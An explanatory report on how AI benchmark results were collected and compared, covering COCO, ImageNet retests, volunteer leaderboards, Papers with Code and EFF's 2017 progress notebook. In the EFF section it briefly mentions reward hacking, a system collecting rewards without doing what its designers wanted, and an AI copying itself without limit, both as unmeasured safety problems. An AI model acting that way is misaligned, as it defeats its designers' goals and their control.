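COCO required programs to recognise objects in more crowded scenes than earlier benchmarks did. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) said that existing systems did fairly well on typical views, such as a bicycle seen from the side and centred in the picture, but struggled when objects were in the background, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. To find such scenes, they searched Flickr for pairs of things, such as "dog + car". Their photographs contained 7.7 labelled objects on average, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC and 3.0 in ImageNet's detection data.

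COCO also required a more precise answer than a box, since most of the area in a box drawn around a person with outstretched arms is background. PASCAL VOC had a segmentation task, in which programs assigned each pixel to a category, but it didn't test whether they could separate two overlapping people. In COCO, each person, dog or chair has its own outline. The score still depends on shared area divided by combined area, but it uses the areas of the outlines instead of the boxes.

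Workers needed more than 22 hours to draw a thousand outlines, and the whole project took over 70,000 hours. Lin and colleagues planned for 91 categories but outlined only 80, dropping shoes because there were too many and street signs because they were hard to label consistently. In dense crowds, workers outlined 10 to 15 people and marked the rest as a single area, which the scoring ignores.

COCO kept all 20 PASCAL categories, so Lin and colleagues could test the same detectors on both benchmarks. They used the deformable parts model, which looks for an object's overall shape and then its parts, and trained one version on each dataset. The table gives the average precision for boxes over the 20 shared categories.

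| | Tested on PASCAL VOC | Tested on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PASCAL VOC | 29.6% | 16.9% |
| Trained on COCO | 26.8% | 19.1% |

The two detectors imply different factors for converting COCO scores to PASCAL scores and joining the two series, 1.75 for the first and 1.40 for the second. Which detector scores higher also depends on the test. The conversion factor varies even more by category. Between PASCAL and COCO, the PASCAL-trained detector dropped from 49.0% to 17.9% on bicycles but only from 50.5% to 45.4% on buses. These figures are for boxes, the task that the two benchmarks share, and the outlines have no earlier series to join.

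The early box scores can't be compared directly with COCO's later ones. COCO's standard score now averages ten versions of average precision, each with a different minimum overlap, from 50% to 95%. The box in the earlier example, with an overlap of 54%, would count as correct in only one of the ten.

### Do better scores mean better vision?

Each new dataset was supposed to represent the visible world better than the last. Torralba and Efros tested this in 2011 by training a simple program to identify which of twelve datasets a photograph came from, using 1,000 photographs from each. It was right for 39% of new photographs, compared with 8% for guessing. A program given only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech's cars were mostly seen from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

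They then trained the same kind of program to recognise cars on one dataset at a time and tested it on all six. Average precision had a mean of 53.4% on the dataset used for training and 27.5% on the others. The gap was most extreme for Caltech-101. A program trained there scored 96.9% on Caltech's own cars but 19.5% on PASCAL's and 7.5% on those in SUN09, a collection of whole scenes, so a near-perfect score on Caltech-101 was little evidence that a program could recognise cars in general.

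The average fall of about half mixes the effect of changing datasets with differences in how hard the tests are. A program trained to find people in PASCAL photographs did better on the other datasets (27.1%) than on its own (20.7%), mainly because Caltech-101 and MSRC, a small collection from Microsoft, were so easy. Comparing programs on the same test is fairer. On PASCAL's cars, the program trained on PASCAL scored 35.2%, and those trained on other datasets averaged 22.7%. But the one trained on ImageNet scored 36.0%, so training on a different dataset did not always lower the score. Each test used only 50 photographs of cars, though it was repeated 20 times, and the methods predate the neural networks of 2012.

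Everingham and colleagues report that networks trained on ImageNet, after some adaptation, also brought large improvements on PASCAL VOC. The progress on ImageNet was therefore useful for at least one other benchmark, even though scores on one can't be converted into scores on the other.

### A second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether systems would do as well on new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's. They took photographs from Flickr from about the same period as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions, and built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny images in ten categories.

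On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet ranked 64th on both the old and new ImageNet sets, and the top model on the old set came third on the new one.

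Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts:

increase = luck in choosing the new photographs + a harder kind of photograph + tuning to the old test

With 10,000 photographs, luck can explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy. Tuning to the old test would undermine the historical record, but if it explained the gains, later models should have lost more than earlier ones. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell by 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model's fell by 10.7, from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between them was 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one, so the progress was real. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison would not reveal a tuning penalty that was the same for every model.

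They also note that newer models lost fewer points, but this may only reflect the use of percentages. They suggest a simple theory in which every photograph has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. The natural scale for accuracy is then a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale AlexNet lost 0.31 units and the best model lost 0.36, so the newer model had no advantage on the new photographs and may have had a slight disadvantage.

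That leaves harder photographs as the main explanation. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that each photograph showed its category, and built three test sets with different levels of agreement.

| Test set | Average agreement | Change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

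All the photographs had correct labels, yet this decision moved scores by 14 points, about the range of scores among neural networks developed after AlexNet. The large drop in accuracy on the matched set is odd, since that set was meant to match the 71% agreement on the original photographs. The matching may have been inexact. Each new photograph got only about ten votes, and a confusing one can get seven of them by chance. Unfiltered search results contain many more confusing photographs than ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of them, so the new set could be harder at the same measured level of agreement.

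Gains in ImageNet scores are more reliable than the scores themselves. An accuracy of 83% depends on both the program and how the photographs were chosen, and another reasonable way of choosing them could have produced 72% or 85%. A gain of 26 points between two programs held up on photographs that neither had seen. But Recht and colleagues deliberately kept the source, period and categories the same, so their result doesn't settle whether the gains would hold up as well on other kinds of photographs. Torralba and Efros had found much larger losses on those.

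### The datasets today

Researchers still use COCO to train and compare detectors. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes it as one of the most comprehensive datasets for this purpose, with 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 categories. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives 1.5 million objects in 80 categories. The larger figures match the original plan, and the 80 categories are those whose objects Lin and colleagues outlined, so any figure for a current benchmark's size needs a date and a version.

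The Caltech collections have become practice material. Ultralytics, a vision software company, recommends Caltech-101 as a clean starting point for training. Its *Caltech-256 Dataset*, dated October 2026, offers 30,592 photographs, 15 fewer than the original. Caltech never defined an official split between training and validation, so Ultralytics made its own, with 80% for training. That gives a program far more training examples per category than the 15 to 30 that were common on Caltech-101, so a high score on this split in 2026 can't be compared directly with the earlier scores.

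## What did volunteer tables of best results record, and why did they stop?

After the ImageNet contest ended in 2017, researchers kept testing programs on its photographs, but they published the results in separate papers. Most benchmarks never had a contest. To find the best result on a test, someone had to read the papers and copy out the scores, and several volunteers did this and published the scores in tables. One table covered vision, one covered speech and one covered language. A fourth, Papers with Code, was meant to cover all of machine learning.

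### Three tables kept by hand

Rodrigo Benenson's "Are we there yet?" listed the best published results on image-recognition datasets such as CIFAR-10. It was probably the oldest of the four, since Gabriel Synnaeve credited it as the inspiration for his speech-recognition table, "WER are we". Synnaeve posted his table on the software site GitHub on 6 August 2015, according to Ecosyste.ms' *wer_are_we*, and invited readers to correct it. "WER" stands for word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

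Each row of GitHub's *wer are we* lists a system's error rates, the paper that reported them, the date and some notes. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, a system called HuBERT reached 1.8% on the clean recordings and 2.9% on the harder ones in June 2021. According to the notes, it was also trained on a much larger collection of unlabelled speech, so the gain didn't come from the method alone. The table covers at least seven collections, according to SourcePulse's *wer_are_we*. As of early 2024, the table had last been updated in June 2022.

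In *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, Ruder introduced NLP-progress, a similar resource for language, because research was moving too fast for people, especially newcomers, to keep up. Even specialists disagreed about which result to beat. Ten language modelling papers submitted to one 2018 conference gave scores for the best existing method that varied by more than 50 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, cite this example from Ruder.

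Ruder created NLP-progress on 22 June 2018. Its page *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing* lists more than 30 tasks for English alone, from parsing to question answering, and relied on readers' contributions. RepositoryStats' *sebastianruder / NLP-progress* shows 805 changes, the last around mid-2024.

The work had become much harder by then. Kardas and colleagues counted over 33,000 machine-learning papers in 2019, after growth of about 50% a year since 2015. At that rate, volunteers had roughly five times as many papers to read in 2019 as in 2015.

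### Papers with Code

Robert Stojnic's company Atlas ML started Papers with Code in 2018 to match papers with their software. By February 2019 the site also had more than 500 tables of best results and covered over 950 tasks, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019).

The site stored each result as a task, a dataset, a metric and a value. For example, the entry for EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network, is "image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844". The first three parts define a leaderboard, and the value determines the network's place on it. This format let a program search or chart the whole collection, which is much harder with tables laid out by hand.

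Facebook took over the site in December 2019, as Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) confirms. Facebook did not disclose the price, though International Business Times reported speculation that it was $40 million. Stojnic and his co-founder Ross Taylor said they had joined "to further accelerate our growth", according to DevClass.

Their team then tried to automate the copying with a program called AxCell. It looks for tables of results in a paper, works out which cells hold datasets, metrics and models, and matches each number to a leaderboard. When Kardas and colleagues compared its output with entries that people had made, it had found only 23% of the results, and 37% of those it returned were right in all four parts. This was better than earlier programs but far too unreliable to run alone, so the site used it to help human editors. An editor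 picked a number in a paper, AxCell suggested five possible leaderboards, and the editor chose one.

AxCell's list had 3,445 leaderboards by April 2020, so Coursera's figure of 1,500, from a blog post by Stojnic, is much too low for the site at its closure.

### The closure of July 2025

Meta, formerly Facebook, does not seem to have explained the closure publicly. The clearest first-hand account is a June 2026 comment on the programmers' forum Hacker News (2026) by a man who wrote that he had handled the purchase for Facebook and managed the team afterwards. He was sad to see the company abandon the site's mission and "let the original community resource rot". In the same discussion, Niels Rogge, the Hugging Face engineer behind the new version, wrote that nobody had maintained the site after the purchase. Neither man gave the date, which comes from Coursera.

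In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud complained that he could no longer find datasets he had uploaded, including one from a 2019 contest on extracting facts about bacteria from text. He said he had received no notice and had found no announcement from the PapersWithCode team or from Hugging Face, where the site's old address now leads.

The results survived because Papers with Code had always offered its whole database for download under a free licence. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a copy from the end of July 2025, with the evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and software, but nobody adds new results to it.

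For the relaunched site, Rogge used AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards, and at first he checked the results himself. He began with well-known papers that he knew held records. This method finds the current leaders quickly but leaves out the ordinary results that show how unusual a record is. The site has since grown to more than 110,000 papers, according to a summary of Rogge in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*.

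### How a record can rise without progress

A table of best results contains what researchers reported, under whatever conditions they chose. The dates can also mislead. OpenCodePapers, another community project, has a LibriSpeech table, *speech recognition on librispeech test clean*, that lists an error rate of 1.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, dated 27 August 2025. The figure comes from a report on a different model, Step-Audio 2, so the date is when that report came out, not when OpenAI's model first reached this level. A system from May 2020 has the same error rate, with a note that its researchers had standardised the text before counting errors.

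A bigger problem is that the best result tends to rise as more results are added, even if methods never improve. Suppose that every new method has a true accuracy of 80%, and that luck moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The first paper reports 80% on average. The second sets a new record if it is luckier, and otherwise the old record stands, so the record can only go up.

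If the luck follows a bell curve and is independent from paper to paper, the record grows like this:

| Papers so far | Average record | Average number of record-setting papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 81.5% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 82.5% | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 83.2% | 7.5 |

The last column doesn't depend on the bell curve. When all methods are equally good, the tenth result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the first ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the best so far. The expected number of records in 100 results is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 5.2. A field that made no progress over 100 papers would still report about five "state-of-the-art" results, counting the first.

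In practice, the effect is smaller because methods tested on the same questions tend to do well on the same ones, so their luck is not fully independent. But researchers often try many versions of a method and publish only the best, so there are more attempts than papers. AxCell's final step had a similar effect because it kept only a paper's best score for each leaderboard.

Luck of this kind can't explain large gains such as the sevenfold fall in error on ImageNet, because chance moves a score on that test by only about a tenth of a point. Luck matters most on small tests where each paper reports a gain of a point or two.

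### Running the old methods again

The best way to check a series of reported gains is to run the old and new methods under the same conditions. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) did this for metric learning, in which a network learns to place pictures of similar things close together, typically for uses such as image search. Papers in the field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006.

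Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 training rules published between 2006 and 2019. They kept the network, image processing and batch size the same for all of them, as far as the rules allowed. They chose each rule's settings with 50 rounds of tuning on half of the categories and kept the other half for the final test. They then trained the network ten times with each rule and averaged the results. The table gives the share of test pictures whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same category.

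| Pictures | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best newer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% (2019) |
| Cars | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% (2018) |
| Products for sale | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% (2019) |

On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss beat every newer rule. On the other two datasets, the best newer rule was ahead by three or four points, a relative gain of less than 5%. This comparison slightly favours the newer rules, because the last column shows the best of twelve.

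Musgrave and colleagues' description of the trend as relatively flat is a little too harsh. On their preferred measure, which takes into account more of the nearest pictures and how they are ranked, the best newer rule beat the contrastive loss by 13% on cars and 7% on products. These gains are modest for thirteen years but larger than the variation between runs.

Luck accounted for only a small part of the exaggeration, and poor baselines for much more. Judging by the published confidence intervals, repeated runs of the same method on birds varied by roughly half a point, so the best of 100 equally good methods would gain a little over a point by chance. Many papers copied low scores for the two 2006 rules without running the rules themselves. Some of those scores seem to have come from a single 2016 paper, whose software compared only *N*/2 pairs in each batch of *N* pictures, or 16 of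 the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. A table compiled from the papers that copied these scores would have repeated the mistake.

Researchers also changed the network along with the training rule. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with older methods that used GoogleNet. Before any training on birds, ResNet50 scored 48.7% and GoogleNet 41.1%. Most papers also had no validation set. They checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest, so the result was again the maximum of several noisy scores, this time from a single experiment.

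Part of the rise in the published scores was still real. Systems improved when researchers moved to stronger networks, but the papers credited the gains to their training rules. Some of the increase therefore helps measure how well computers can match pictures, but hardly any of it shows how fast metric learning itself improved.

Armstrong and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about information retrieval, the study of search engines, in 2009. They found that papers kept reporting improvements, but mostly over weak baselines. But on ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that the gains carried over to new photographs, so readers have to judge a table's reliability one benchmark at a time.

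### Mapping thousands of benchmarks

The tables also let researchers study many benchmarks at once. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the Papers with Code data for vision and language, which covered 3,765 benchmarks and 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too few to show a trend.

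To compare benchmarks with different metrics, Ott and colleagues measured each new record as a share of the total improvement so far:

*r* = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

If a benchmark's records are 50, 60, 70 and 75%, the total improvement is 25 points, and the three steps are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of that total. The formula shows when progress happened but not how much there was, because a benchmark that went from 90% to 91% also runs from 0 to 1.

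Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 series of records by shape, using only those with at least five entries over at least a year. About 43% of the series grew fairly steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat for a time and then jumped. They concluded that progress on benchmarks is hard to predict and that many benchmarks saturate quickly.

The first conclusion is safer than the second. A flat line may reflect researchers' loss of interest in the test, saturation, or what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Luck alone also produces this shape. In the example above, the record gained 1.5 points in the first ten papers and 1.7 in the next 990, and after rescaling it would look like a nearly saturated benchmark.

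Gaps in the data may explain some of the sudden jumps. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found that 14 reported a new record. This suggests that about 291 of all the papers set records, of which Papers with Code had 95, or a third. Because the sample included only 14 such papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half. If volunteers missed several small improvements in a row and then entered a large one, steady progress would look like a standstill followed by a sudden jump.

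Many benchmarks also fell out of use. New language benchmarks appeared fastest between 2015 and 2018, and from 2019 many stopped producing records. The number that researchers had apparently abandoned was highest in 2021, though Ott and colleagues warn that this is partly because their data ended soon afterwards. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. Among datasets first used in 2018, 35% of a sample of popular ones had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. A leaderboard may attract researchers, or the makers of a promising dataset may be more likely to build one.

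Despite these faults, the tables preserved thousands of dated results that nobody else had collected in one place. EFF copied Benenson's and Synnaeve's data into its notebook in 2017, and the AI Index also drew on such tables. Because the entries cite the original papers, a later researcher can check which network and training data produced a score, remove unfair comparisons and look for missing results. This is slow, but much faster than starting with the 33,000 papers from 2019.

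## What did the EFF project of 2017 build?

In June 2017, Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of EFF published a notebook that recorded scores on existing tests, as the volunteer tables did, and was also meant to show where AI had no good tests. The notebook was a web page that combined text, tables and the code that drew the charts, and anyone could suggest corrections on GitHub.

Eckersley, in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, wrote that AI technologies already had "serious policy implications". EFF, a digital-rights group, warned in its launch post, which InformationWeek's *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers* credits to Eckersley and Gennie Gebhart, that badly designed machine learning could violate privacy, threaten safety and make injustice worse. It wanted journalists and policymakers to see such risks coming. The project offered no forecast. Asked when artificial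 general intelligence would arrive, Eckersley and Nasser said they didn't know and that the project was not meant to find out.

Eckersley and Nasser merged data from eight earlier collections and filled the gaps from research papers. Four of the collections appear above: Benenson's vision table, Synnaeve's speech table, Grace's study and the Swedish chess ratings. The others were a list of AI progress measurements by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI*, a survey of tests that ask questions about pictures, and a comparison of reading tests. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, supported the work.

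The project automated only part of the merging. One program read Benenson's web pages, and people then edited the results by hand. The program skipped more than 30 results from PASCAL VOC's detection task, so the notebook has no series for that task, which was one of the main vision benchmarks of the previous decade.

### Problems, metrics and measurements

The notebook organizes its data in a hierarchy. A *problem* is an ability, such as understanding images, and it can have subproblems. Each problem can have several *metrics*, and each metric has *measurements*, which are the scores of particular systems on particular dates.

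For example, a contributor recording AlexNet's ImageNet result would start at the problem "Vision", go to its subproblem "Image classification" and choose the metric "Imagenet Image Recognition". The measurement consists of a date (13 October 2012), the system's name, its error rate (0.16422) and links to the contest results and the paper that described the network.

The ImageNet table has nine rows. Most are for contest winners, but for 2014 it lists the 7.4% error rate of a network called VGG instead of Google's winning 6.7%. Another row, dated April 2015, has an error rate of 4.58% and the name "withdrawn". That rate would have been a record at the time, so anyone who draws a line through the best results has to notice the name and leave the row out.

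Eckersley and Nasser marked ImageNet as solved. They set target scores for many metrics and seem to have counted a metric as solved once a result passed its target. The Hutter Prize shows how much a metric's status depended on its target. It measures how many bits a program needs to encode each character of English text, so lower is better. In a copy of the notebook from about August 2017, the best result was 1.313 and the metric was marked unsolved. By late September, Eckersley and Nasser had added a result of 1.27, dated March, and marked the metric as solved.

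The target must therefore have been between 1.27 and 1.313 bits per character. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that people achieve between 0.6 and 1.3, so the target was at the easy end of the human range. To reach 0.6, the best program would still have needed to cut its score by more than half.

Three tags compare problems with human ability. "Agi" means that most capable people can do the task, so an artificial general intelligence could too. "Super" means that only the very best people, or whole organisations, can do it, and "verysuper" means that nobody can yet. Eckersley and Nasser called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one. They left the "agi" tag off the problem of avoiding reward hacking, in which a system collects rewards without doing what its designers wanted. Their reason was that people are only partly resistant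 to it themselves, and they gave addiction as an example.

Some of the metrics were more like goals than tests. One required a single system that could solve every other solved problem in the notebook, so it became harder whenever another problem was solved. Another required a program that could find new machine-learning results in online papers. Such a program would have done much of the work of maintaining the notebook, and Papers with Code later tried to build one with AxCell.

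### How much had AI solved?

The August copy of Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* lists 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements. Of the 129 metrics, 61 (47%) were solved.

Of the notebook's 129 metrics, 58 each cover a single game for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. Researchers had trained programs to play dozens of these games. Programs had solved 46 of the Atari metrics, but only 15 of the other 71.

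| What is counted | Total | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 129 | 61 | 47% |
| Atari games | 58 | 46 | 79% |
| All other metrics | 71 | 15 | 21% |
| Other metrics marked either "solved" or "not solved" | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Problems that most capable people can solve ("agi") | 27 | 2 | 7% |

The fourth row is included because about 40 of the other metrics have only a question mark, apparently for lack of a target. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, is one of these, even though the notebook has more than 30 scores for it. The share of metrics solved is 21% if those metrics are counted as unsolved and 50% if they are left out.

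Of the 15 solved metrics, 12 are tests with scores: chess, Go, one reading test, four image tests and five speech tests. The other three have no scores. Eckersley and Nasser manually marked them as solved, with links to papers that proposed suitable methods. One of these metrics covers training a system on private data without collecting the data in one place, and the other two cover adjusting a system's error rates so that they are equal across groups of people. A paper that proposes a method is much weaker evidence than a score that beats a target, so 12 of 68 (18%) may be a fairer figure for the share solved.

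The individual series are much more useful than these percentages, which are not good estimates of how much of AI was solved. The percentages depend on which tests researchers had built and how finely the notebook divided them. If Eckersley and Nasser had treated Atari as a single benchmark with one average score, the overall share would have dropped from 47% to about 21% without any change in what programs could do.

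Atari dominates the measurements as well. The tables for Alien, Amidar, Assault and Zaxxon have 20 rows each. If the other games have about as many, Atari accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 1,636 measurements. The last line of code in the archived notebook counts the metrics with "Atari" in their name, so someone on the project had evidently wondered about Atari's share.

The count of 34 problems without a metric overstates the gaps, because ten of them are broad headings, such as "Vision", whose metrics belong to subproblems. The other 24 had no metric at any level. They included learning an important fact from a single example, finding security bugs in software and knowing when an answer is uncertain. This list of gaps was one of the most original parts of the project, since a table of best results can't show abilities that nobody has tested.

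### Two ways to start an Atari game

Even a single Atari game can have more than one series of scores. Researchers varied the start of each game in two ways so that programs couldn't just memorise a sequence of moves. In one, the program did nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30. In the other, it took over from a position that an expert human had reached.

The two methods give very different results. On Alien, DeepMind's DQN program scored 1,620 with the first and 634 with the second. On Amidar, the best score was 2,354.5 with the first and 283.9 with the second. The notebook counts Amidar as solved, but might not have if it had used only scores from the second method.

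Eckersley and Nasser labelled most of the scores with the method used, so readers can separate those scores by method. But each game's table includes scores from both methods, so a line through the best scores would compare programs that faced different tasks.

### When did a result happen?

Researchers often post a paper online, revise it and publish it at a conference months later, so Eckersley and Nasser wrote rules for dating results. If several versions of a paper gave the same score, contributors were to use the date of the first version. If a later version improved the score, they were to enter the first score with its own date, or both scores if both were interesting.

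One example is a paper on *gated-attention readers*, programs that answer questions about news stories. On a test based on the *Daily Mail*, the notebook lists the paper's results as 78.1% in June 2016 and 80.9% in December. A contributor who read only the final version and used the date of the first would have dated the improvement six months too early.

Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly their first 100 measurements. They asked contributors to link to a specific version of a paper after checking it, so that anyone could see which older entries still needed checking. These early entries are only about 6% of the total, but they may well include many of the best-known results.

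Other dates are approximate. Many of the older vision results fall on 1 July, and every LibriSpeech result falls on the 23rd of a month. These were probably placeholders used when only the year or month was known. A placeholder of 1 July can be wrong by six months, which matters little on a chart covering a decade but could reverse the order of two results from the same year.

### Errors in the data

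Some results appear twice because the notebook combined several collections. It lists a 12.6% error rate from the paper *Deep Speech* on Switchboard, a test of transcribing telephone calls, under both 7 and 23 December 2014, with different names for the system. It also lists the Atari game Pitfall! twice, as "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!", and counts both entries as unsolved. With the duplicate removed, programs had solved 46 of 57 games.

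Misspelt tags caused similar trouble. One problem was tagged "languge", which the program treated as a separate subject. StarCraft, a real-time war game, was wrongly listed under games that require a player to understand and speak a language.

These mistakes barely affect the trends, since a duplicate can't raise the best score. Errors in the scores are more serious. On SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford, the August copy gave two different systems the same results, 77.678 on one measure and 84.888 on the other. By late September, one of them had 78.706 and 85.619 instead. Apparently someone had copied the wrong row, and the error was later corrected. The open format made such corrections easy, but they depended on people still reading the tables.

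### Old and new tests on one chart

When a new benchmark replaced an older one, Eckersley and Nasser usually drew both series on the same chart, in different colours, without converting the scores. They did this for VQA 1.0 and 2.0, two sets of questions about photographs.

This cautious choice left readers to work out how the two series fit together. The best score on VQA 1.0 was 66.5%, from a system called MCB in June 2016. The best on VQA 2.0 was 70.3%, in July 2017. Treated as one series, the scores show a gain of less than four points in about a year.

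The notebook's tables contain some overlap, however. MCB scored 62.3% on VQA 2.0, 4.2 points lower than on VQA 1.0. An older system scored 54.2% on VQA 2.0, while the description of its software gives 58.2% for VQA 1.0, a difference of about four points. If the new test was about four points harder, the real gain in that year was roughly eight points, twice as large as it seemed. Two systems are not enough for a reliable conversion, and the MCB entries may be for slightly different versions. Even so, a rough correction is better here than comparing scores in the two colours directly.

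Translation had the same problem. Researchers tested systems on a new set of news articles each year and scored them with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a professional one. The archived notebook shows English-to-German results for the 2014 and 2015 articles on one chart, again as separate series.

Eckersley and Nasser were less careful with chess. Most of their table consists of the Swedish list's year-end leaders, taken from Wikipedia, but they combined these in a single series with several ratings from CCRL and one for Deep Blue from Quora, a website where users answer each other's questions. Deep Blue has 2,725 points in May 1997, and the Swedish leader has 2,418 that December. In 2006 the rating falls from 2,995 points for one version of Rybka on CCRL's list to 2,902 for a later version on the Swedish list. Neither drop is evidence of a change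 in the strength of chess programs, because the lists set their scales differently.

### Testing earlier winners again

The Loebner Prize was harder to chart because its questions changed every year. The best score was 89.2% in 2014, 83.3% in 2015 and 90% in 2016. Rose, Izar and Mitsuku took part in both 2014 and 2015, and their scores fell by 14.2, 11.6 and 5.0 points. All three are unlikely to have become worse, so the questions were probably harder in 2015.

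Retesting earlier winners, as Eckersley and Nasser proposed, would have shown how much of the fall in scores came from harder questions. Rose, the 2014 leader, scored 75% in 2015. If its 2014 version had also scored 75% on the 2015 questions, harder questions would explain the whole fall. If the old version had scored 85%, about four points of the fall would have come from the questions and ten from changes to the program.

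The proposal needed only a working copy of each old program and some extra judging. It would have worked best with several old programs, because the falls of 5 to 14 points suggest that new questions don't affect every chatbot equally. It also had to begin while the old programs still ran.

### Safety without scores

EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI might cause harm, but the notebook was least useful in this area. It tagged 11 problems "safety", including avoiding harmful side effects, coping with unfamiliar situations and preventing an AI system from copying itself without limit. Only one had any metrics. That problem was detecting pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles, which matters for self-driving cars, and its five metrics were all collections of pictures of pedestrians.

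None of the five had any scores. Such tests involve a trade-off, since a program that detects more pedestrians usually also raises more false alarms. Eckersley and Nasser had not decided how to turn this into one number, and left a note in the code to import the data later. The notebook therefore had a thoughtful list of safety problems but no measurements of progress on them.

### How the project ended

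Eckersley and Nasser hoped that a coalition of organisations would eventually support the notebook as a community project. They told people who asked why a dataset was missing that there were "a tiny number of us and this is a large task". The project kept growing for at least a few months, and between August and late September it gained 66 measurements and five metrics, all of them for school science exams.

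EFF's archived page does not explain why the work stopped after 2017. The most likely reason is a shortage of people, since few did the work and the literature was growing fast, but neither EFF nor the repository's introduction confirms this. The code may have changed later. SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, an automatic listing, dates the last change to the repository to around 2021, but it does not show what changed, which could have been simple maintenance.

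The project's data stayed in use after the project ended. In December 2018 Papers with Code set up a program to gather existing tables of results, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sota-extractor*, and EFF's notebook was one of its sources. The instructions for the program, *sota extractor*, describe a format with tasks, subtasks, datasets and rows of results, which is close to EFF's own structure. But the format has no place for a target score, a "solved" mark or a tag comparing a task with human ability, so the scores could move to the new site only without EFF's judgements about what they meant.

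## How did the first three AI Index reports choose and drop measures?

EFF's notebook depended on a few people and stopped growing within a year. The AI Index also began in 2017, but it had a university's backing and is still running. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project to follow AI's effects over a century. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) describes the index as an independent project under that study's umbrella, with some start-up money from Google, Microsoft and ByteDance. Jack Clark of OpenAI, who had compiled one of the lists that EFF merged into its notebook, sat on the index's steering committee.

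From the start, the Index separated "volume of activity" from "technical performance", which Stanford HAI, the institute that hosts the Index, explains as the "how much" and the "how good" of the field. Conference attendance and investment in start-ups are measures of activity, while a program's accuracy at recognising images is a measure of performance. Only performance measures show what machines can do, and they were always the smaller part. In the 2018 report, activity fills 37 pages and technical performance seven. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) tracked three times as many data sets as the year before, but only one of its nine chapters was on technical performance.

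Measures of activity, such as paper counts, are also hard to compare between editions. For the 2018 report, the publisher Elsevier counted AI papers with a new method based on about 800 keywords and found roughly twice as many as the 2017 report had shown.

### Which measures stayed?

The first report had eight technical measures. The table tracks these and the main later additions through the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, the next edition after 2019.

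| Measure | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | Included | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Visual question answering (VQA) | Included | Dropped | Restored | Kept |
| Parsing | Included | Kept | Dropped | – |
| Translation | Included | Kept | Commercial systems only | Number of services only |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | Included | Dropped | Restored | Kept |
| Speech recognition | Included | Dropped | – | Restored, new recordings |
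| Theorem proving | Included | Dropped | – | Restored, new metric |
| SAT solving | Included | Dropped | – | Restored, new metric |
| ImageNet training time | – | Added | Kept | Kept |
| COCO outlines | – | Added | Dropped | Other COCO tasks |
| ARC (school science questions) | – | Added | Kept | Dropped |
| GLUE (language tasks) | – | Added | Kept | Dropped |
| SuperGLUE (harder language tasks) | – | – | Added | Kept |
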